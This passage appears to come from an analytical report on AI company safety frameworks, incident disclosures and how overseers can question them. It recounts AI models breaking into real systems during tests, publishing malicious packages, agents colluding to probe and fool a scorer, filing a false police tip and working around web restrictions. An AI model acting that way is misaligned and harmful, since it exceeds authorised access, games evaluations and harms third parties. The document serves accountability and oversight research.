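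Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to accept it, mainly because they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcome the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes, in which it assesses the overall danger and explains why it went ahead, and its new Roadmap of safety goals. But they still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits to such risks in a report while defending the release, this won't cause the alarm that breaking a promise to pause would have. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic ought to be pushing harder for regulation.

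Some of the new wording is more exact than the old. The earlier policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The current policy has a higher one, which a model can meet by replacing all of the company's research staff at up to five times the cost. Anthropic will also apply it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. A footnote defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. But meeting the threshold no longer triggers anything like a halt. Instead, Anthropic promises security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of the model's alignment, and reports that an outside expert reviews. A reader would misjudge the change by looking only at the threshold or only at what Anthropic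 promises to do when a model meets it.

### Two assessments of the frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute, which had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to early June 2026. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. The institute recommends that Anthropic restore its promise to pause and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override their safety advisers.

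Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they would support a slowdown or pause if competitors joined in. These proposals barely count as promises by the standard of the seven parts because, as the institute notes, they don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would rule on disputes.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for drastic action on AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The finding about pause pledges deserves more weight than the difference between a C and a C+, because readers can check it against the old and new texts, while the grades are averages of personal judgements. The evidence also ends before August, when OpenAI paused some training without waiting for its competitors, which shows that a company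 can weaken its promise and still act on the danger.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, but in far more detail. They scored those of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54%.

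Companies can't excuse their scores by saying that nobody could yet write a better framework, because each part of one has already been written. But even a framework combining the best of current practice would score only 54%. Companies may reasonably object to the comparison with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that the scoring was subjective, and that they measured whether a commitment was on paper, not whether it was any good or whether the company kept it. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific ones. The study came out in 2025 and doesn't cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

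The paper finds that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave them discretion over major steps, including pausing development. Most also don't make clear who has the final say. All twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, often because they rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

### When discretion can be checked

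Companies have good reasons not to specify everything in advance. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document", and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what safeguards will be enough. For example, Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. If OpenAI had tied a promise to the public test in 2025, it would have had to keep using a measure it no longer trusted.

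This argument justifies flexibility about tests and safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a company can't name the person who decides or commit to publishing the reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the median company (20%) and the best combined practice (75%) was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies have less excuse for being vague about who decides than about what to measure because, as the researchers suggest, they can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

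Outsiders can check a discretionary decision if the company has to leave a record of it. OpenAI's framework requires one when the company lowers its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are. These conditions leave OpenAI plenty of discretion, but it can't use the exception secretly without breaking the rule. The framework didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone when it decided that "in conjunction with" limited its duty on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI did explain that reading in the system card, which allowed the Midas Project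 to object.

Dated goals are even easier to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date (1 January 2027), the method of assessment (a report comparing the two sets of findings) and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September. A reader can check this report against the original goal and see that the comparison left out chemical weapons. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and its policy describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

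Earlier versions of a framework also matter, because a company can rewrite the promises it would have broken and then keep every promise in the current version. Anthropic (2026) publishes its earlier policies with marked-up copies showing each change. These copies are necessary because the company issued five versions between February and July.

Some facts will never appear in a public document, however well the company words it. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes and publishing results. If their access extends that far, the groups could find out how many employees were using a model before its release, and therefore whether a duty that depends on "large-scale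 internal deployment" had begun.

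## Checking a company's account against later and independent ones

Few readers can check a company's account of events from the inside, but anyone can compare it with one from outside investigators or one the company gives a few weeks later. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to explain why their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both explanations changed.

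A reader can compare the accounts side by side and mark every change in the stated cause of the event, who acted and why, how sure the writer is, and how much the account covers. A change doesn't prove that the earlier account was dishonest or that the later one is right, but it shows the reader where to look for a reason.

### Anthropic in July and September

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models had attacked three real organisations during these tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which came from the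 outside firm Irregular, was online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name closely matched that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then stopped when it identified them as real.

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment of how the models had behaved.

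| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and a misconfiguration | A misconfiguration, followed by misaligned behaviour |
| Who acted | Three Claude models; Anthropic and Irregular, as the parties to the misunderstanding | Four Claude models; Anthropic, as the company that trained them |
| Motive | Claude believed that the real systems were part of the exercise | The models kept pursuing the task and explained away evidence against continuing |
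| Certainty | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | The July claims about belief were too strong |
| Scope | Three incidents in six runs, the earliest in April | Four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January |

Anthropic wrote in September that it should have avoided "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had written. Someone counting hedges would have found the July post fairly careful, but most of the hedges weren't about Claude's beliefs. Anthropic used "we believe" and "closer to" when it classified the incidents, and conceded that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp. It did not hedge when it wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation".

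Anthropic widened its search because the first one had missed some transcripts. In July, it searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found the missed transcripts. They contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

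In July, Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its impact, and reported that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had also deleted a user's account, which nothing in the July post had hinted at.

The later account also had mistakes. Anthropic wrote in September that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes, but later corrected this to less than an hour, close to the July figure. It also withdrew a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, because the model had got into only one.

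### The evidence for the change

Anthropic's main new method was resampling, in which researchers go back to a chosen point in the record of a run, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue. If they make it clearer that a target is real and the model stops, its mistaken belief that the target was simulated probably affected its behavior. If the model behaves the same way, that belief is a weaker excuse.

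When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, clearer evidence raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. After reading a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

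Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the run. Mythos 5 could evidently read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish, and this is the clearest support for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

Anthropic's most encouraging result in July came from the research model, the newest of the three. The company listed the model's decision to stop among the grounds for "cautious optimism". In September, researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, for up to ten actions at a time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic said the original outcome was possibly lucky, but added that a model with many separate chances to stop may still stop eventually. If each stretch of ten actions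 gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions depend on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

To test whether newer models behave better, researchers built a simulated version of the exercise, with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

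These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severe action, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. The test therefore can't cleanly separate a reckless model from one that has spotted a test, and Anthropic couldn't remove this problem. AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

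The assessment describes a human decision that the July post left out. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". It cites a comparison in which a version trained on more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning. An overseer who had only the July post would have asked about network settings and had no reason to ask how Anthropic chose between the two versions.

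### The misconfiguration still has no author

Neither account identifies who left the test machines online. The phrase "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" at least includes Anthropic, but it doesn't explain what each side had understood. Perhaps Anthropic assumed that Irregular would cut off the internet and Irregular assumed that Anthropic wanted it on, or perhaps a request to cut it off never reached the person who set up the machines.

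Anthropic's later posts place the error further from the company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, puts the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", and the September assessment has similar wording. The words "misunderstanding" and "us" are gone from the description, and "the same third-party partner" replaces Irregular's name. The new wording may be more accurate, since the machines were in Irregular's environment. Anthropic said in July that Irregular was running its own investigation, and an account from Irregular would be the obvious one to compare with Anthropic's.

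Anthropic did accept some responsibility. In July, it listed checks that both it and Irregular could have made, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" let Anthropic commit to the work without admitting that the fault was its own. In September, it traced a separate fault to "our evaluation harness", its testing software, which had prevented the early version of Opus 4.6 from abandoning its task, though the model tried eight times.

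Press coverage, like the original account, did not say who caused the misconfiguration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quoted the sentence with "due to a misconfiguration" and explained that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That fairly describes how the models got online, but most of the assessment is about what they did afterwards.

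### Whether Claude "believed" it

The word "believed" affects who gets the blame, because people usually blame somebody less for harm done under an honest and reasonable mistake. In July, Anthropic called the models' mistake "arguably" reasonable. If the belief was sincere, the fault lies mostly with whoever left the machines online and told the models that the machines were offline, but if it was closer to an excuse, more of the fault lies in the models' behaviour, and so in the training that produced it.

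*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns against drawing conclusions about AI "scheming" from striking episodes. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which, it argues, scientists relied too heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. The paper addresses research that might attribute bad intentions to models. Its warning applies equally to flattering descriptions, such as the one in Anthropic's July post, which attributed an innocent belief on the same kind of evidence, a handful of runs without a controlled comparison.

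Patel's defence of mental verbs, that some behaviour is hard to understand without them, still holds where the verb predicts what the model does, so writers needn't give them up. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company. When researchers added proof of this, it accessed the company's site about as often as before (67% of reruns, compared with 69%). The rate fell to 23% when they added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited it. "Opus 4.7 believed that it was allowed to attack a real company" therefore predicts its behaviour quite well, even though, whenever researchers asked who had authorised it, the model answered that nobody had.

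"Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation" predicts much less, since the model acted the same way when it wrote that the internet might be real. "Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems" would also be too strong, because the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak signs of unspoken doubt. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

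A company can report such an incident without settling that question. "Claude wrote that it was in a simulation" is accurate whichever side is right, and in September Anthropic mostly used similar verbs, such as "stated". Its new terms, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", sound as mental as "believed", but Anthropic defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when doing so could cause harm. Readers can check for that tendency in the record of what the model did.

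### What OpenAI's models were after

In its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and that "all evidence" suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the hacking test, ExploitGym. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but it gave only this motive, and "all evidence" implies that nothing pointed to another. OpenAI also wrote that the models inferred that Hugging Face "potentially hosted" solutions. Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI, reported this with more certainty, writing that the models had "correctly surmised" that the solutions were there.

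OpenAI's July account refers only to "the models" and doesn't mention that agents were working together. Five weeks later, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

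The investigators also found that many agents had little need to steal an answer. Early on, agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that counts as the answer to a task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

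The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The results support the claim that the scorer mattered at least as much as the solutions, but they don't show that OpenAI was wrong to mention solutions.

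By 26 August, the day the investigators published, OpenAI had changed its account. It still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", but it also described agents "frequently reasoning about how to pass" the grader. It wrote that in many cases this reasoning kept them attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. The two August accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The investigators' full report and a short summary of it share a title. The summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason for joining.

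The July phrase "a rather narrow testing goal" fits the new evidence worst. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so they could gather information for the others, and 21 of the 100 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group.

The motive also affects the remedy. If agents only wanted to steal answers, better protection for the answers might be enough. If they were trying to satisfy an imagined scorer on tasks they couldn't solve honestly, OpenAI also needs to examine the tasks it set. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

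### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about their data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They couldn't run the research model that carried out most of the attack.

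Greenblatt's summary gives the period as 7 to 13 July, but according to the full report, OpenAI had set it as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The difference matters because the longer period includes 27 June, when the on-call staff advised letting a test continue. The investigators still couldn't assess that advice, because their agreement covered only seven questions about the agents and the test, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI itself had asked for one of the seven questions, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

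OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without letting them say so in the text. They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

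Their reliance on AI for the analysis is a bigger weakness on the question of motive. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

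The two August accounts are also not fully independent of each other. The investigators relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew partly on their findings when it wrote its own report. Both accounts describe agents worrying about the scorer, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate inquiries would provide. However, the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published, so they can't have copied its emphasis.

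Other reviews by METR had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't retrace much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

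Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own hacking incidents for at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than the ones OpenAI offered in July, and METR could use this access to find out who misunderstood whom about the internet connection.

### Haste, new evidence or self-interest

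Anthropic blames the weakness of its July analysis on its wish to disclose quickly, and the dates support this. It began its search on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on the 27th and published on the 30th. A week was too short to run all of September's tests. But haste doesn't explain the choice of "Claude believed" over "Claude wrote", since neither takes longer to write. In the same post, Anthropic also reported evidence against its own conclusion. Opus 4.7 had recognised a real system and kept attacking, and Mythos 5 had called publishing the package "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation.

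New evidence explains more of the change. It includes the resampling tests and a 4 August report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration couldn't explain those actions. The fourth incident probably had little influence, since Anthropic examined it only briefly and found it less worrying than the others.

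Self-interest may have shaped the July post too. Anthropic ended it with four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, all of which favoured Anthropic. A company that sells models would also rather report a faulty test setup than a faulty model. Anthropic went against that interest in September, when it admitted a training mistake and published the transcript of the worst run. The September account still had some advantages for Anthropic, because it had already replaced the worst-behaved model and METR was about to see the transcripts anyway. But overconfidence seems a better explanation of the July post than deceit. Anthropic had announced in July that it was talking to METR about a review, so deliberately misleading readers about transcripts that outsiders were likely to read would have been risky.

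OpenAI had even less time, since it published its first account one day after connecting its agents to the attack. It guessed that the models were stealing solutions, which was natural because they had broken into a site hosting test data. The guess was also convenient, because a model too eager to pass a test sounds less alarming than hundreds of agents working together to fool a scorer. OpenAI published the more alarming version itself five weeks later, which is evidence against a cover-up. The phrase "all evidence suggests" may have been careless or only premature, depending on how many of the transcripts OpenAI's staff had read by 21 July.

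## Turning a reading into questions for oversight

After several rounds of disclosure, outsiders still don't know who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 or who left Anthropic's test machines online. Closer reading won't reveal either, so someone has to ask the companies. The questions should be too specific for them to answer by repeating what they have already published.

### From a finding to a request

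| What the reader found | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A missing agent | "cybersecurity evaluations resumed" (OpenAI) | Which role decided, when, on what evidence, and who could have stopped it? |
| A vague hedge | a "very low" risk (Anthropic) | What range of probability do staff have in mind, over what period, and which results support it? |
| A misuse claim | safeguards to "disrupt threat actors" (OpenAI) | What did the company train the model to do, whom did it give access, and which safeguards did it leave out? |
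| A claim about the model | the models "were hyperfocused" (OpenAI) | What did training reward, and had staff seen this behaviour before? |

Asking for the decision-maker's role shows how senior they were without exposing an individual. Asking for the date lets overseers compare the decision with what staff already knew. By 7 July, for example, responders had made their finding about the message board ten days earlier. Asking "Who could have stopped it?" covers cases where nobody made a decision. If nobody at OpenAI ever considered monitoring its hacking tests, the company could truthfully answer "nobody" to "Who decided to run without monitors?", even though someone presumably had the power to switch them on.

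A question shouldn't assume what the reader hasn't established. "Why did you hide the June warning?" assumes that someone hid it, which invites a denial. "Did whoever approved the restart know about the 27 June finding?" can be answered with "yes", "no" or "we have no record", and an overseer would learn something from each answer.

It is also better to request records from before the incident became public, such as the alert, the ticket or the message approving the restart, than to ask for a new explanation. The company would write that explanation too, and could again leave out the people involved.

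When asked about a hedge, a company may reply that it has no estimate of the risk. Anthropic gave roughly that answer about sabotage risk. Overseers can then ask for an upper limit, or ask what result would make staff stop using the hedged label.

### Whose intention?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

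"Unintended" in the title doesn't show who lacked the intention, but a later passage shows that it was Anthropic. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) quotes that passage, in which the company writes about models using real sites "in ways we didn't intend". Anthropic is therefore backgrounded in the title, not suppressed. The title can also be read as calling Claude's behaviour an accident, because an unintended action in everyday English is usually one that the doer didn't mean, such as knocking over a glass. That reading doesn't fit "exploiting" and "working around", which describe purposeful acts.

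But that "we" covers many people. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was "tasked with" making up sample tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form to indicate that it might have information about a killing. Presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted a false murder tip. But somebody, probably deliberately, set a model to perform tasks on live pages picked at random, and many web pages have forms.

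In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the test machines were online by mistake. But Rijo explains that the wider search included tests in which Anthropic deliberately turns on internet access to grade Claude on real-world tasks. For those tests, an overseer should ask about Anthropic's decision to allow access, not about a misconfiguration.

Five questions follow from the wording:

| Wording | Question | Answered already? |
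|---|---|---|
| "unintended" | Whose intention did the actions go against? | Yes, Anthropic's |
| "tasked with" | Which role approved letting a model act on live pages picked at random, on what evidence, and who could have stopped it? | Not by this wording, which leaves out who set the task |
| "minimal real-world impact" | How many cases did staff find, in how many runs, and how did they check the effects? | No; Rijo notes that the post gives neither number |
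| "persistence" | What did training reward when Claude couldn't finish a task? | Partly; Anthropic says it is changing its training |
| "notified each agency involved" | When did staff find each case, and who decided when to tell the agency? | Partly; the agencies have been told, and the date is public for Philadelphia |

"Tasked with" comes from the news report, so an overseer should search Anthropic's full post for the missing role before sending the second question.

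Anthropic calls most of the behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The term fits the case of the data behind a fee well, but it fits the police tip less well, because nothing in the Associated Press account suggests that Claude had met an obstacle. Claude had a page and an instruction to invent a task and carry it out. If the tip wasn't a case of persistence, training Claude to give up more readily wouldn't prevent another such tip, but keeping it off live forms would.

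The fifth question matters because the right remedy depends on the reason for the delay. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the day Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the tip. Better monitoring would help if most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed, while a deadline for notification would help if staff had known for weeks.

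Police supplied some of the evidence for "minimal" impact. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Readers have this second account because the department went public. Anthropic didn't name most of the other organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't check how small the impact was.

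*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), published by the news site Auton AI News, identifies one of the agencies as the State Department. It reports that Claude sent the department 20 incomplete visa applications, in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If the dates are right, the August applications came after Anthropic had begun its review in July, and an overseer could ask why the tests could still reach the live site. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring works. According to Rijo, the company says its new tool blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how the tool would handle unfamiliar ones.

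### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, besides making large developers follow their own frameworks, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law as passed in 2025 covers four kinds of incident:

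- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the files that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A false tip in a spam folder is none of these, and the other October cases probably aren't either, so the law gives Californians no right to hear about them. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It injured nobody, and a company could argue about whether a hacking test is "designed to" provoke deception.

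When the duty does apply, the report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could describe the whole event in passive sentences that don't say who acted and still comply. These reports are also exempt from public records requests, so journalists can't count on reading them.

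The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and describe the chain of events and the root cause as far as they know them. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, what would overturn that judgement, how they decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. Within the organisation, they must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks to particular parts. An official who reads "we therefore release" in a system card can look for the decision in the model report, though the public may see only a summary.

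The White House added its own demand after the October disclosure. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive to secure AI systems. Cross reports that a new task force told companies to disclose "unauthorised" agent behaviour immediately, calling this "not optional". "Unauthorised" raises the same problem as "unintended". A company could say that its staff authorised the test in Philadelphia, or that they never authorised the tip.

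### Named companies and unnamed deciders

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the Californian and European rules, and parts of it are unusually clear about who does what. "OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance" with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes". Updates can come from any of several named roles, including the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer and the General Counsel. The legal department runs the update process, and two boards or their committees see any major change. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major changes within 30 days.

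A regulator therefore knows which company to write to and, if necessary, to fine. But a company can be accountable for a decision without outsiders learning who made it. It is also unclear how much power the Irish directors have. An EU official might ask whether the directors could stop a release in Europe or a training run in California, and whether they have ever tried.

The section on incidents is much vaguer. Potential incidents "are triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate", and OpenAI will gather information for the authorities if "an incident is determined to be reportable". Neither passage shows who decides. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a slow or reluctant decision-maker could use up the time. OpenAI refers readers to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan for the procedures, so an overseer should ask for it. If it describes what actually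 happens, a better sentence would be "The Chief Compliance Officer decides whether an incident is reportable and records when the first employee learned of it".

The framework's risk definitions could also affect what OpenAI looks for. California's law lists "a cyberattack" alongside murder, assault, extortion and theft among the things a model might do without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes the other four but omits the cyberattack. Its separate category for cyber offence covers "enabling" attacks and gives lower barriers for "malicious actors" as an example, so it mostly treats the risk as misuse. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would still count as loss of control if the model evaded its developer's controls, because the definition mentions such evasion. Still, OpenAI's reason for omitting the cyberattack is worth asking about.

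### METR's plan for investigations

Existing registers of AI incidents can repeat the gaps in company accounts. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Anthropic's July incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes them to "misconfigured test environments". The summary, which an AI wrote, doesn't identify who misconfigured them. A register could avoid this by including a separate field for the human decision that preceded the incident and allowing "unknown" as an entry.

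METR proposed going much further on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards on, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fix would address it.

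For this, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they could also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months, and suggests narrower ones first. Its investigation with Redwood Research a few weeks later was one of these. It fell well short of the full list, since OpenAI didn't let the investigators run the main model involved.

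The proposal drew on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from May, which documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and information for the report. The incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

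METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales, "overreach" (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted) and "deceptiveness" (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales measure the agent. Most of the questions in the July proposal, as The Decoder summarises them, are also about the model and its training. Those questions would have covered the missing safeguards at OpenAI, but an investigator could answer nearly all of them without asking why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June. That question ought to be on the list for the interviews with staff.

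### How air accident investigators work

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, healthcare and industry as fields where formal systems collect data on near-misses as well as accidents. Anthropic's October cases are mostly near-misses, and publishing such cases voluntarily is worth encouraging.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents. Its investigators can enter the site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, and subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer usually supply technical experts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The NTSB chooses the questions and writes the conclusions. OpenAI's outside investigators, by contrast, had to keep to an agreed list of questions.

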